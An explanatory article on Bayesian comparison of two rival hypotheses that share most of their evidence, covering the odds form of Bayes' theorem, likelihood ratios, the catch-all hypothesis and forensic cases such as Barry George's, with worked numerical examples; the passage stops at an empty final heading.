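# Bayesian comparison of rival hypotheses that share much of their evidence

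## Probabilities, odds and evidence

Bayesian comparison of hypotheses uses the rules of probability to judge which of two rival explanations is more probable given the evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century British clergyman whose posthumously published essay on chance contains the theorem on which the method rests. Astrophysicists, forensic scientists, psychologists and economists use versions of it, as do philosophers who argue over questions that no experiment will settle. In a common and awkward case, two hypotheses fit nearly all the known facts about equally well but differ over a few. Whether those few facts should decide the matter depends on how strongly they support one hypothesis over the other, how probable each hypothesis was beforehand, and how the rest of the evidence changes their relative probability.

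Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence*, part of an online text on reasoning, gives a household example of two hypotheses that share evidence. The car keys are missing from their hook, and either someone in the house borrowed them or a thief took them. Both explanations account for the empty hook and for the owner's failure to find the keys in a coat pocket. But a thief who takes car keys almost always takes the car too, while a borrower sometimes leaves it, having wanted, say, the door key on the same ring. The owner then sees the car in the drive. Borrowing now looks much more likely than theft, and the owner can work out how much more likely from a few rough numbers.

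### Degrees of belief

Probability here means rational degree of belief, the confidence in a proposition that a person's information warrants. It ranges from 0 for propositions the information rules out to 1 for those it makes certain. Frequencies often determine what the degree of belief should be, but a degree of belief is not itself a frequency. These keys vanished only once, for one reason, yet their owner can still have better grounds for one explanation than for the other.

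Every probability in a comparison depends on background information, K, which is whatever the reasoner takes for granted, whether or not it is stated. P(A | K) denotes the probability of A given K. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes compared probability to distance. A place is three miles away only in relation to another place, and a proposition is probable only in relation to some body of knowledge. New knowledge gives the proposition a new probability without showing that the old one was a mistake. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys made a similar point in *Scientific Inference* (1931) with the example of a man walking to catch a one o'clock train. A church clock shows five to one, and the station is a quarter of a mile away, which he can comfortably walk in five minutes. He has reason to be more confident of catching the train if he meets an astronomer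 who vouches for the clock, and less if a crowded omnibus passes him and he foresees a queue for tickets.

Keynes and Jeffreys both held that a body of data fixes the correct probability of a proposition, so anyone who assigns a different one has made an error in reasoning. Subjective Bayesians, in the tradition of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, allow rational people to start from different probabilities as long as they obey the rules of probability. The mathematics is the same either way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out, and the disagreement matters mainly for where the starting probabilities come from. In *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys (1948) objected to readers who took him for a disciple of Keynes. He noted that his first papers with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch came out before Keynes's book, and he attributed the similarity to the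 Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson, whose lectures Keynes and Wrinch had both attended.

The conditional probability of A given B is the share of B's probability in which A is true as well. For any B with a probability above zero,

P(A | B) = P(A & B) / P(B)

The probability of A given B can differ greatly from the probability of B given A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American death rates. Of the Americans alive on 1 January 2000, 2.4 million died during the year. About 16.6 million were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of these died. The probability that a person died, given that he or she was 75 or older, is therefore 1.36/16.6, or 8.2 per cent. The probability that a person was 75 or older, given that he or she died, is 1.36/2.4, or 57 per cent.

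Here the hypothesis, H, is "this person died in 2000", and the data, D, are "this person was 75 or older". The 57 per cent is the *likelihood*, P(D | H), the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The 8.2 per cent is the *posterior probability*, P(H | D), the probability of the hypothesis given the data. Before the person's age is known, the hypothesis has a *prior probability* of 2.4 in 275, or just under 0.9 per cent.

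The term "likelihood" is confusing because in ordinary English a likely hypothesis is a probable one. In the technical sense, a hypothesis can have a likelihood of 1 and still be absurd. If there were gremlins that always steal car keys, the key hook would certainly be empty, but an empty hook is no reason to believe in gremlins. Likelihoods are useful because people can often agree on them when they agree on little else. For example, two doctors who disagree about whether a patient has a disease may both accept the test's error rates.

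The philosopher Elliott Sober, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayes’ Theorem*, says that a prior is merely "in place prior to taking the new evidence into account". It need not be prior to all experience, since the posterior after one fact serves as the prior for the next.

Odds express probabilities as a ratio. A horse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning has a 7 in 12 chance. Strictly, the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. For two rivals, H1 and H2, a more useful ratio is P(H1)/P(H2), the odds of H1 against H2, which makes sense even when other possibilities remain open.

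### The odds form of Bayes' theorem

The theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability in a few lines. Multiply out the fraction, with the data in the place of A and the hypothesis in the place of B, and keep K in the background throughout:

P(D & H | K) = P(D | H & K) × P(H | K)

This is the product rule, and a picture of proportions makes it plain. If borrowing accounts for 40 per cent of missing keys, and the car stays put in 25 per cent of borrowings, then borrowing with the car left behind makes up a quarter of 40 per cent, which is 10 per cent. The same joint probability also splits the other way round, into P(H | D & K) × P(D | K). Set the two expressions equal, divide by P(D | K), and the result is Bayes' theorem:

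P(H | D & K) = P(D | H & K) × P(H | K) / P(D | K)

The trouble lies in the denominator. P(D | K) is the probability of the data whatever the explanation, an average over every hypothesis that might be true, including those that nobody has thought of. It is usually hard to estimate and sometimes impossible. But it contains no reference to any particular hypothesis, so it is the same number in the formula for H1 as in the formula for H2. Divide the first formula by the second and it cancels:

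P(H1 | D & K) / P(H2 | D & K) = [P(D | H1 & K) / P(D | H2 & K)] × [P(H1 | K) / P(H2 | K)]

In words, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces the odds form to a 1921 paper by Wrinch and Jeffreys, in which the two competitors are a scientific law and its negation. Wrinch and Jeffreys were responding to a puzzle from the philosopher C. D. Broad. Suppose that a class has n members and that the number with some property is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n. If someone examines m members and finds that they all have the property, the probability that all n have it is only (m + 1)/(n + 1). For example, if someone examined a thousand of a million apple trees and all of them bore apples, the probability that all million do would be about one in a thousand. Jeffreys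 thought this preposterous. He and Wrinch avoided this result by giving the law its own prior probability, which did not shrink with the size of the class and which evidence could then raise.

In the keys example, Skillful Reasoning supposes that the owner starts with a probability of 0.4 for borrowing and 0.2 for theft. The probability of finding the car in the drive is 0.25 if the keys were borrowed and 0.01 if they were stolen. The prior odds for borrowing against theft are 2 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 25, so finding the car in the drive raises the odds to 50 to 1.

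Counting cases gives the same answer without the formula. The remaining 0.4 belongs to a third possibility, that the owner mislaid the keys, and it is simplest to assume that the car is then certain to be in the drive. Out of 1,000 such mornings:

| What happened to the keys | Mornings | Car still in the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Someone borrowed them | 400 | 100 |
| A thief took them | 200 | 2 |
| The owner mislaid them | 400 | 400 |

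Seeing the car rules out every morning on which the car had gone. That leaves 100 borrowings and 2 thefts, or odds of 50 to 1. The ratio of the upper two rows would be the same whether the bottom row held 400 mornings or 40,000, which illustrates how P(D | K) cancels.

The owner needs the bottom row to get a probability instead of a ratio. The car is in the drive on 502 mornings, and borrowing explains 100 of them, so the posterior probability of borrowing is about 0.20. Converting odds of 50 to 1 into a probability of 50/51, or 98 per cent, would be badly wrong, because that conversion is valid only when the two hypotheses are the only possibilities. The ratio still sets an upper limit on the probability of the less probable hypothesis. If theft is a fiftieth as probable as borrowing, its probability cannot exceed 0.02, whatever other explanations there are.

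### Confirmation, high probability and favouring

The car in the drive favours borrowing over theft by a factor of 25, yet it lowers the probability of borrowing from 0.40 to 0.20. The probability of theft falls much further, from 0.20 to 0.004, while the probability that the owner mislaid the keys rises from 0.40 to 0.80. Everyday talk of evidence "supporting" a hypothesis does not distinguish between ideas such as favouring it over a rival and raising its probability.

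Data *confirm* a hypothesis when they raise its probability, that is, when P(H | D & K) is greater than P(H | K). The philosopher Rudolf Carnap warned that "confirmation" can also mean how firmly the evidence as a whole supports a hypothesis. *Probability and Inductive Logic* (Eagle 2023) draws the same distinction between incremental support and overall support, which is probability on the total evidence. In what follows, confirmation always means the increase in probability.

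Evidence can greatly raise the probability of a hypothesis and still leave it improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* gives the example of a drug test that is correct for 95 per cent of heroin users and 90 per cent of non-users, in a population where 3 per cent use heroin. Among 10,000 people there are 300 users, of whom 285 test positive, and 9,700 non-users, of whom 970 test positive. A positive result therefore comes from a user in 285 cases out of 1,255, or 23 per cent. The result raises the probability of heroin use more than sevenfold, but the person is still probably not a user. People who overlook this commit what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Conversely, evidence that lowers the probability of a hypothesis from 0.99 to 0.95 disconfirms it but leaves it very probable.

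Data *favour* hypothesis H1 over H2 when they are more probable if H1 is true than if H2 is true, whatever the priors of the two hypotheses. How best to measure the strength of this support is disputed. The favoured hypothesis may still be the less probable one. For example, severe headache, muscle aches and fatigue fit both Lyme disease and influenza. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustrative figures, 3 per cent of emergency patients with these symptoms have Lyme disease and about 27 per cent have flu, while fever accompanies 90 per cent of the Lyme cases and 70 per cent of the flu cases. A fever therefore favours Lyme disease over flu by 9 to 7. It also confirms both, raising the probability of Lyme disease to about 13 per cent and of flu to about 89 per cent. These sum to more than 100 because a few patients have both illnesses. The odds for flu against Lyme disease fall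 from about 9 to 1 to about 7 to 1, so a doctor who had to choose between them should still choose flu.

### Several facts at once

Real comparisons rest on many facts, and judging by only one of them can mislead. Carnap's requirement of total evidence is a rule to use all the relevant evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he treated P(H | E) as a fair guide to betting on H only for someone whose total relevant evidence is E. Comparing hypotheses under this rule requires the probability of all the relevant facts together under each hypothesis.

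Repeated use of the product rule supplies it. For three facts the *chain rule* is

P(E1 & E2 & E3 | H & K) = P(E1 | H & K) × P(E2 | E1 & H & K) × P(E3 | E1 & E2 & H & K)

and longer lists continue in the same way. Each fact gets its probability on the assumption that the hypothesis and all the earlier facts are true. The order is free, since the product comes out the same, so a reasoner can begin with the facts on which two hypotheses agree and leave the point of difference until last. The likelihood ratio for the whole collection is then the product of the ratios at each step. The empty hook is certain whether a borrower or a thief has the keys, so it contributes a ratio of 1 and changes nothing between them. The car contributes 25.

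During the Second World War, the mathematician Alan Turing used such ratios to break the German Enigma cipher. He called the ratio the "factor", and his wartime assistant I. J. Good later named it the "Bayes factor". Turing worked with its logarithm, which turns the multiplication into addition, so each new fact adds to or subtracts from a running total. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce had called this logarithm the "weight of evidence" in 1878, and Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, judged the topic almost as important as probability.

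The references to earlier facts in the chain rule are easy to omit, and omitting them can cause large errors. Suppose a neighbour rings the owner to say the car is in the drive. Taken alone, the call would favour borrowing over theft nearly as strongly as seeing the car did. But the owner has already seen the car, and given that it is there, a truthful neighbour is as likely to report it after a theft of the keys as after a borrowing. The ratio for the call is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 50 to 1. An owner who multiplied by 25 again would count the same evidence twice and get odds of 1,250 to 1.

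## Stating two hypotheses that can be compared

The hypotheses about the missing keys were easy to compare. Nobody can both borrow a set of keys and steal it, most people have some idea how thieves and borrowers treat cars, and the only other explanation, that the owner had mislaid the keys, had its own probability. Hypotheses in science and law are rarely this easy to compare. A badly stated pair can give a misleading answer even if every step of the calculation is correct.

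### Rivals must exclude each other

The philosopher Branden Fitelson gives an example in which someone draws a card from a well-shuffled pack and announces that it is a spade. Let H1 be "the card is the ace of spades" and H2 be "the card is black". If H1 is true, the card is certain to be a spade. If H2 is true, the probability of a spade is one half, since half the black cards are clubs. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 in favour of H1. Yet the announcement makes H2 certain and raises the probability of H1 only from 1 in 52 to 1 in 13.

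The arithmetic is correct, since the prior odds of H1 against H2 are 1 to 26 and doubling them gives 1 to 13. The mistake is to treat the two hypotheses as rivals. The ace of spades is a black card, so H1 can be true only if H2 is true, and no evidence could make H1 more probable than H2. Fitelson used the example against the principle that the likelihood ratio alone determines which hypothesis the evidence favours. One reply is to limit the principle to hypotheses that cannot both be true.

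Changing H2 to "the card is a black card other than the ace of spades" fixes this by making the two hypotheses mutually exclusive. Of those 25 cards, 12 are spades, so the likelihood under H2 is 12/25 and the likelihood ratio is 25/12, or slightly more than 2. The prior odds of 1 to 25 become posterior odds of 1 to 12.

Overlaps can be harder to spot in practice. A patient can have Lyme disease and influenza at once, so a doctor weighing the two should compare "Lyme disease without flu" with "flu without Lyme disease" and treat the double infection as a third hypothesis. Similarly, a historian who attributes a war to economic causes may not disagree with one who attributes it to political causes, unless one of them claims to have identified the main causes.

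### Auxiliary assumptions

A hypothesis usually yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about instruments, circumstances and other theories. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that when such a prediction fails, we can deduce only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false.

Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, discusses a case from Galileo's time. On Copernicus's theory the Earth travels round the Sun, so the stars should appear to shift slightly over a year, an effect called parallax. Astronomers looked for it and saw none. This was expected both on Ptolemy's older theory, in which the Earth stands still, and on Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the Sun goes round a stationary Earth and the other planets go round the Sun. Copernicans could explain the failure only by supposing that the stars were too far away for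 the shift to be visible. Salmon considers this explanation blatantly ad hoc, and people understandably thought it improbable, but it was true. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel published a measurement of the parallax of a nearby star, about a third of an arcsecond, which is far too small for Galileo's instruments to detect.

How should an astronomer in 1610 have counted the missing parallax? Suppose he thought that, if Copernicus was right, there was a 1 in 20 chance that the stars were distant enough to hide it. (The figure is only for illustration.) He could leave the distance out of the hypothesis. The probability of seeing no parallax is then 1/20 on Copernicus's theory and 1 on Tycho's, so the observation favours Tycho by 20 to 1. Or he could write the distance into the hypothesis, as "Copernicus is right and the stars are enormously far away". The likelihood now rises to 1, but the longer hypothesis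 has a lower prior. With A for the auxiliary assumption, the product rule gives

P(H1 & A | K) = P(H1 | K) × P(A | H1 & K)

and the last term is 1/20. Both methods shift the odds towards Tycho by the same factor of 20. The error to avoid is adding the auxiliary, taking the likelihood of 1 that comes with it, and keeping the old prior.

Whether to doubt the theory or the auxiliary depends on how probable each was beforehand. An astronomer who started with even odds between Copernicus and Tycho would end at 20 to 1 for Tycho. One who started at 1,000 to 1 for Copernicus, because of other evidence that the Earth moves, would still favour Copernicus by 50 to 1 and conclude that the stars are very far away.

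Assumptions that both sides accept, such as that the telescope works, can go into the background information K. An assumption that only one side needs is part of what that side has to defend. Sometimes each side has auxiliary assumptions that, together with its hypothesis, make all the known facts certain. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds of the two hypotheses with their auxiliaries. Salmon's example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. After the 1979 discovery of a rock layer unusually rich in iridium near Gubbio, Italy, Luis and Walter Alvarez argued that an asteroid or comet impact had caused the extinction. Other scientists blamed massive volcanic eruptions and built a detailed scenario of their own. If both scenarios account for everything known so far, the next step is to look for an observation that the two predict differently.

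### The catch-all hypothesis

Galileo also observed that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. Copernicus's theory predicted this with certainty, and Ptolemy's ruled it out. The phases would prove Copernicus right only if one of the two theories had to be true. Tycho's system predicted the same phases, and there might have been other systems that nobody had yet devised.

Two hypotheses are *exhaustive* if one of them must be true, and rival theories seldom are. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, Salmon gives the example of the nineteenth-century dispute over whether light consists of waves or particles. The two theories could not both be true, but nobody could be sure that either was, and both turned out to have insuperable difficulties. A complete list therefore needs a third hypothesis, that both are false. Salmon follows the philosopher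 Abner Shimony in calling this the catch-all hypothesis.

Adding the catch-all makes the list complete, but someone then has to say how probable the data are if the catch-all is true. Salmon calls this question "utterly intractable", because the catch-all covers every theory that nobody has thought of yet, and an answer would require predicting the future history of science. In *The “catch-all” factor*, a discussion published in 1962, the statistician George Barnard raised the difficulty with his colleague Leonard Savage, who was content to add "something else" to the bottom of the list because its probability was usually very small. Barnard asked how probable it is that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, proposed giving the unlisted hypotheses a prior of ε, the usual mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity, and calculating as if none of them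 were true. Barnard replied that "choice of letter has an emotional significance" and that ε might be anything up to 1.

Salmon's own remedy is to compare two theories with each other instead of evaluating each one alone. The odds form of Bayes' theorem makes this possible because it contains neither the prior nor the likelihood of the catch-all. Scientists should prefer the first theory if the posterior odds are above 1, and the second if they are below 1. Salmon excludes the catch-all from the comparison because he does not consider it a genuine scientific theory.

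This is a sensible rule for a scientist deciding which of two theories to work on. It is less satisfying for people who want to know whether a theory is probably true, including scientists, engineers who rely on the theory, and jurors who have to convict or acquit. A theory can be more probable than a poor rival, such as Ptolemy's astronomy, and still be improbable. In a comment on the exchange with Barnard, the philosopher Deborah Mayo objects that a comparison can favour one hypothesis over another without anyone being able to say that there is evidence for either.

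A small example shows how much the two questions can differ. H1 and H2 each have a prior of 0.3, the catch-all has the remaining 0.4, and the table gives the likelihood of the data under each hypothesis. Each posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of the three products, which is 0.41.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
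| H2 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Catch-all | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.78 |

The data favour H1 over H2 by 2 to 1, but the probability of H1 still falls by half, as the probability of borrowing did when the owner saw the car. Data raise the probability of a hypothesis only if they are more probable under that hypothesis than on average across the whole list. Here the average is 0.41, and the data have a probability of only 0.2 under H1.

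In a real case, nobody would know that the catch-all's likelihood was 0.8. But a likelihood must lie between 0 and 1, which limits H1's posterior probability. If the catch-all made the data impossible, H1's probability would rise to 0.06/0.09, or 0.67. If it made them certain, H1's probability would fall to 0.06/0.49, or 0.12. The data raise H1's probability only if the catch-all's likelihood is below 0.275. This threshold and the lower limit depend on the catch-all's prior of 0.4, which is a guess. The upper limit does not, because it is H1's share of the pair's combined probability once the data are taken into account.

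You also get two-thirds if you give H1 and H2 priors of 0.5 each and forget the catch-all, a practice that Mayo criticises. Lindley would defend the figure as the probability of H1 given that one of the two is true. That is correct, but people tend to drop this condition when they report the result. Egon Pearson, another statistician at the 1962 discussion, teased Lindley about this habit.

The choice of rival can make a hypothesis look much better than it is. Fenton (2016), in *Confusion over the Likelihood Ratio*, imagines a man who claims he can toss a fair coin so that it lands heads 90 per cent of the time. He tosses ten heads in a row. This has a probability of about 0.35 if he has the skill and about 0.001 if he is just lucky, so the result favours skill over luck by about 350 to 1. But he may have used a double-headed coin, which would make ten heads certain. If the three explanations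 start out equally probable, the ten heads lower the probability of skill from 0.33 to 0.26 and raise that of cheating to 0.74.

The choice of rival can also hide the support that evidence gives a hypothesis. In another of Fenton's examples, Joe holds tickets 3 and 99 in a raffle with 100 tickets. The winning ticket has blown away, but a reliable witness saw that it was an odd number in the nineties. Five tickets fit that description and one of them is Joe's, so the probability that he won rises from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5. The organisers propose that the winner was 95, 96 or 97. The witness's report has a probability of 2/3 if the organisers are right and 1/2 if Joe won, so it favours their hypothesis over Joe's, even though it made Joe's ten times as probable as before.

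Fenton also describes a criminal case, with the places changed, in which an expert compared soil from a suspect's car with soil from two sites. One was the crime scene, near the suspect's home in Dorset, and the other was 500 miles away in Perth. The soil from the car matched Dorset better, but the suspect had never driven the car outside Dorset, so this was no evidence that he had been at the scene. A useful rival hypothesis would have been that the soil came from a site a few miles from the scene.

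### Neutral evidence and the Barry George case

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 is *neutral* between the two hypotheses, but it can still be valuable, as Fenton (2016) shows in *Problems with the Likelihood Ratio method for determining probative value of evidence*. Suppose DNA from a crime scene matches a defendant, again called Fred, who has an identical twin named Joe. One person in 10,000 has this DNA profile. The match is certain whether the DNA came from Fred or Joe, so it is neutral between them, and the defence asks the court to disregard it. But the match nearly rules out everyone else. If Fred, Joe and "some other person" were equally probable sources beforehand, the match raises Fred's probability from 33 per cent to just under 50 per cent. If a good alibi cuts Joe's prior to 2 per cent, and the other two possibilities are equally probable, the match raises Fred's probability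 from 49 per cent to 96 per cent.

Fenton concludes that the likelihood ratio measures the value of evidence only when one hypothesis is the negation of the other. He criticises guidance from the Royal Statistical Society that requires the hypotheses to be mutually exclusive but does not require them to be exhaustive. The guidance is defensible as long as everyone remembers that the ratio compares only the two stated hypotheses. A ratio of 1 between Fred and Joe means that the match does not help to tell the twins apart, but the ratio does not measure how much the match should matter to a jury deciding whether the DNA is Fred's.

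The same issue arose in an English murder case. In April 1999 a gunman shot the television presenter Jill Dando outside her home in London. Almost a year later police searched Barry George's flat and took a coat. In its pocket a forensic scientist, Robin Keeley, found one particle of firearm discharge residue, about a hundredth of a millimetre across, with the same constituents as residue from the murder. At the trial in 2001 Keeley said that innocent contamination was most unlikely. The Court of Appeal's *George v R* (2007) notes that nobody asked him how likely it was that a particle would be in the pocket a year later if George had fired the gun. The jury convicted George after hearing how likely the evidence was under only one hypothesis.

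Keeley later estimated that the probability of finding one or a few particles was 1 in 100 whether or not George was the killer. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, holding that the jury had been misled about the particle. The jury at the retrial did not hear about the particle and acquitted George.

Fenton, Berger and colleagues (2013), in *When ‘neutral’ evidence still has probative value*, accept that a ratio of 1 would make the particle irrelevant to guilt if the hypotheses were "George shot Dando" and "George did not shoot Dando". Keeley used that pair for his estimate, but the experts and judges did not keep to it. A report by the Forensic Science Service, which the court quoted, compared "George shot Dando" with "George had nothing to do with the incident". That comparison omits the possibility that George was involved but someone else fired. If a particle was much more or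 much less probable in that case than in the other two, finding one would change the probability that George was the gunman, even though it was neutral between the report's two hypotheses. How much it would change depends on the prior probability of the missing possibility.

The judgment's second slip, which probably matters more, is to switch between two kinds of hypothesis. Fenton and colleagues distinguish hypotheses about the source of a trace from hypotheses about who committed the offence, and they warn that a likelihood ratio for one kind generally gives no information about the other. In places the judgment describes the particle as equally probable whether or not George was the killer. Elsewhere it considers only two sources for the particle, innocent contamination and the gun that killed Dando, and gives each an even chance.

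These are very different claims. George admitted that only he wore the coat, so if there was an even chance that the particle came from the murder weapon, there was at least roughly an even chance that he had fired it. For someone who had previously put his guilt at 1 in 10, the particle would then have been strong evidence for the prosecution, with a likelihood ratio of about 9 or more. Keeley, however, put the probability of finding the particle at 1 in 100 on both hypotheses. If stray contamination was as probable for a guilty George as for an innocent one, his estimate implies that the murder weapon added almost nothing to that probability, and the particle almost certainly came from somewhere else.

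Fenton and colleagues are therefore right that the judgment's arguments, taken word for word, do not establish that the particle was neutral. This does not show that George was guilty or that the court should have upheld the conviction. In his summary of the paper, *Barry George case* (2013), Fenton takes no position on the case as a whole and grants that the original trial may have overstated the particle's value as evidence, which might have been reason enough to doubt the verdict.

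Comparing a hypothesis with its negation avoids these traps but does not solve Salmon's problem. "George did not shoot Dando" covers many different stories, and its likelihood is the average of their likelihoods, weighted by their probabilities. Forensic scientists can sometimes estimate such an average by checking how often residue turns up in the pockets of people who have not fired a gun. This is not possible for the negation of a physical theory, which includes theories that physicists have not thought of.

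### What a non-exhaustive comparison still proves

A comparison that ignores the catch-all can nevertheless establish something about the probability of a single hypothesis. Suppose that H1 and H2 exclude each other and that, on the same evidence and background information, H1 is the more probable. Because they exclude each other, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1:

P(H1) + P(H2) ≤ 1

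Since P(H1) is greater than P(H2), replacing P(H1) with P(H2) makes the sum smaller:

2 × P(H2) < P(H1) + P(H2) ≤ 1

Dividing by 2 gives P(H2) < 1/2, so H2 is more likely to be false than true, whatever the catch-all contains and however well it predicts the data. In the worked example, P(H2) would stay below 1/2 even if the catch-all's likelihood were 0 instead of 0.8. If H1 is r times as probable as H2, then P(H2) is at most 1/(1 + r), so a larger lead gives a tighter limit, as it did for theft in the keys example.

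The proof requires H1 to be more probable once the priors are included, so a likelihood ratio above 1 is not enough. It also requires the hypotheses to exclude each other. For an unseen card from a full pack, "it is not the ace of spades" has a probability of 51/52 and "it is not an ace" has a probability of 48/52. Both can be true, so the second can be less probable than the first and still be far above one half.

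The result gives anyone who believed H2 a reason to give it up, but H1 may also be improbable. In the worked example, the probability of H1 is 0.15.

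## Dividing the evidence and weighing what remains

The proof that H2 is probably false works only if H1 is more probable than H2 on all the evidence, and few people can judge all the evidence at once. It is easier to pick out the facts on which the two hypotheses clearly disagree, estimate how strongly those facts favour one hypothesis, and then check whether the remaining evidence could cancel the result. A short derivation shows what that check has to establish.

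### The three-factor formula

The facts on which H1 and H2 make clearly different predictions are the *discriminating data*, D. All the other relevant evidence is the *remaining evidence*, R. The formulas below omit the background information K to save space, although every probability still depends on it and people can disagree about what it should include. For D and R together, the odds form of Bayes' theorem gives

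P(H1 | D & R) / P(H2 | D & R) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(D & R | H1) / P(D & R | H2)]

By the product rule,

P(D & R | H) = P(R | H) × P(D | H & R)

Substituting this for each hypothesis splits the likelihood ratio in two:

P(H1 | D & R) / P(H2 | D & R) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(R | H1) / P(R | H2)] × [P(D | H1 & R) / P(D | H2 & R)]

The posterior odds are therefore the prior odds, times the likelihood ratio for the remaining evidence, times the likelihood ratio for the discriminating data given that evidence. Fundira and Purves (2018) use the same formula in *Bayesian naturalness, simplicity, and testability applied to the B-L MSSM GUT* to compare theories of particle physics. They point out that researchers usually focus on a few particular measurements rather than all the relevant data.

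By Bayes' theorem again, the first two factors multiply to give P(H1 | R) / P(H2 | R), the odds of H1 against H2 given the remaining evidence, before accounting for D.

In an invented example, a doctor has to decide whether a patient with a fever, a cough and a rash has infection A or infection B. The two infections never occur together, and A is half as common as B. Fever with a cough appears in 30 per cent of A cases and 33 per cent of B cases. Among patients with a fever and cough, 60 per cent of those with A also have a rash, compared with 5 per cent of those with B.

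| Patients | Infection A | Infection B | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 to 2 |
| With fever and cough (R) | 300 | 660 | 1 to 2.2 |
| With a rash as well (D) | 180 | 33 | 5.5 to 1 |

The formula gives the same result: 1/2 × 0.30/0.33 × 0.6/0.05 is about 5.5.

### How nearly level the rest must be

If the odds on the remaining evidence are exactly 1, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio for D, so the discriminating data alone determine which hypothesis is more probable. If the odds are near 1, the posterior odds are close to that ratio. The requirement that H1 and H2 be nearly equally probable given R is the *equiprobability condition*. The philosopher Paul Draper relies on it in an argument about theism.

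The condition demands more than the verdict needs. Write L for the likelihood ratio of D given R. H1 is more probable than H2 on all the evidence exactly when

P(H1 | R) / P(H2 | R) > 1/L

The rash has an L of 12, so A ends up more probable than B if it was more than a twelfth as probable as B before the doctor counted the rash. The odds of A to B were 1 to 2.2 at that point, well above the threshold. There is no upper limit on A's earlier odds, because remaining evidence that favours A only increases any lead it already has.

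How close to even the other odds must be therefore depends on L, so we need some idea of L before we can call two hypotheses "roughly equal" in the sense that matters. If L is 1.2, odds of 0.8 are too low, since the product is 0.96. If L is a million, odds of one in a thousand are ample, since the product is 1,000.

Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper published long after his death, gives a code-breaking example in which both numbers are extreme. Three intercepted messages of a new type each have V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th. Turing guessed that the probability of a cipher having such a rule was about 1 in 5 million. If the letters are random, the probability of VG in those places is 1 in 676 for each message, or about 1 in 309 million for all three. The odds are therefore about 60 to 1 for the rule. With only two messages, L would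 have been about 457,000, and the odds would still have favored chance by 11 to 1. Turing added that the argument was partly fallacious because it ignored other possibilities, such as VG standing for a common pair of letters like TH.

The same threshold shows how wrong the doctor's figures would have to be to change the diagnosis. The table varies one input at a time and gives the value at which A and B become equally probable.

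| Input | Value used | Value at which the verdict flips |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of A against B | 1 to 2 | 1 to 10.9 |
| Fever and cough, given A | 0.30 | 0.055 |
| Fever and cough, given B | 0.33 | none (it would have to be 1.8) |
| Rash, given A, fever and cough | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Rash, given B, fever and cough | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Even if every B patient had the fever and cough, A would still lead by 1.8 to 1. Errors in the other inputs could put B ahead only if they amounted to a factor of about 5.5, which equals the posterior odds because the formula only multiplies and divides. Some errors of that size are easier to make than others. If the 5 per cent comes from a few dozen patients, the true figure could easily be 10 or 15 per cent, whereas hospital records would probably show whether B was eleven times as common as A.

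Varying one input at a time makes the result look more reliable than it is, because errors in the same direction multiply. If each of the five inputs is off by a factor of just 1.4 in A's favour, the two infections are equally probable.

### Equal prediction and equal probability

The equiprobability condition requires that H1 and H2 be equally probable given the remaining evidence R. This is easily confused with the claim that they predict R equally well, which means that P(R | H1) equals P(R | H2). The doctor's infections predict the fever and cough almost equally well, but B is still more than twice as probable as A given those symptoms, because it was twice as common to start with.

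In *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* (1995), the physicist Giulio D'Agostini gives an example in which this confusion could end a friendship. A man meets an old friend in a pub, and they draw cards to decide who pays for the drinks. The friend wins, and keeps winning over the following days. D'Agostini assumes, for simplicity, that a cheat always wins. An honest player wins half the time. The man starts with a 5 per cent probability that his friend is a cheat.

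Suppose that everything else he has noticed is equally probable whether his friend is cheating or honest. The odds of cheating given that evidence are still 1 to 19, so L has to exceed 19 before cheating is more probable than not. Each win doubles L. After four wins L is 16 and the probability of cheating is 46 per cent, and after the fifth L is 32 and the probability is 63 per cent. If he mistakenly treated cheating and honesty as equally probable before the card games, he would conclude after a single win that his friend was probably cheating.

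Two hypotheses can also be nearly equally probable given R even though they predict R very differently. In another example, whose facts he apologised for as "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate", Turing supposed that one man in five dies of heart failure. He considered a man who had died in bed, whose father had died of heart failure, and whose bedroom was on the ground floor. The ratios in favour of heart failure are 8/3 for dying in bed, 2.4 for the father and 10 for the bedroom. Take the bedroom as D and the other two facts as R. The prior odds of heart failure are 1 to 4 and R favours it by 6.4 to 1, so the odds given R are 1.6 to 1. The bedroom then raises them to 16 to 1.

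### When only the last factor is known

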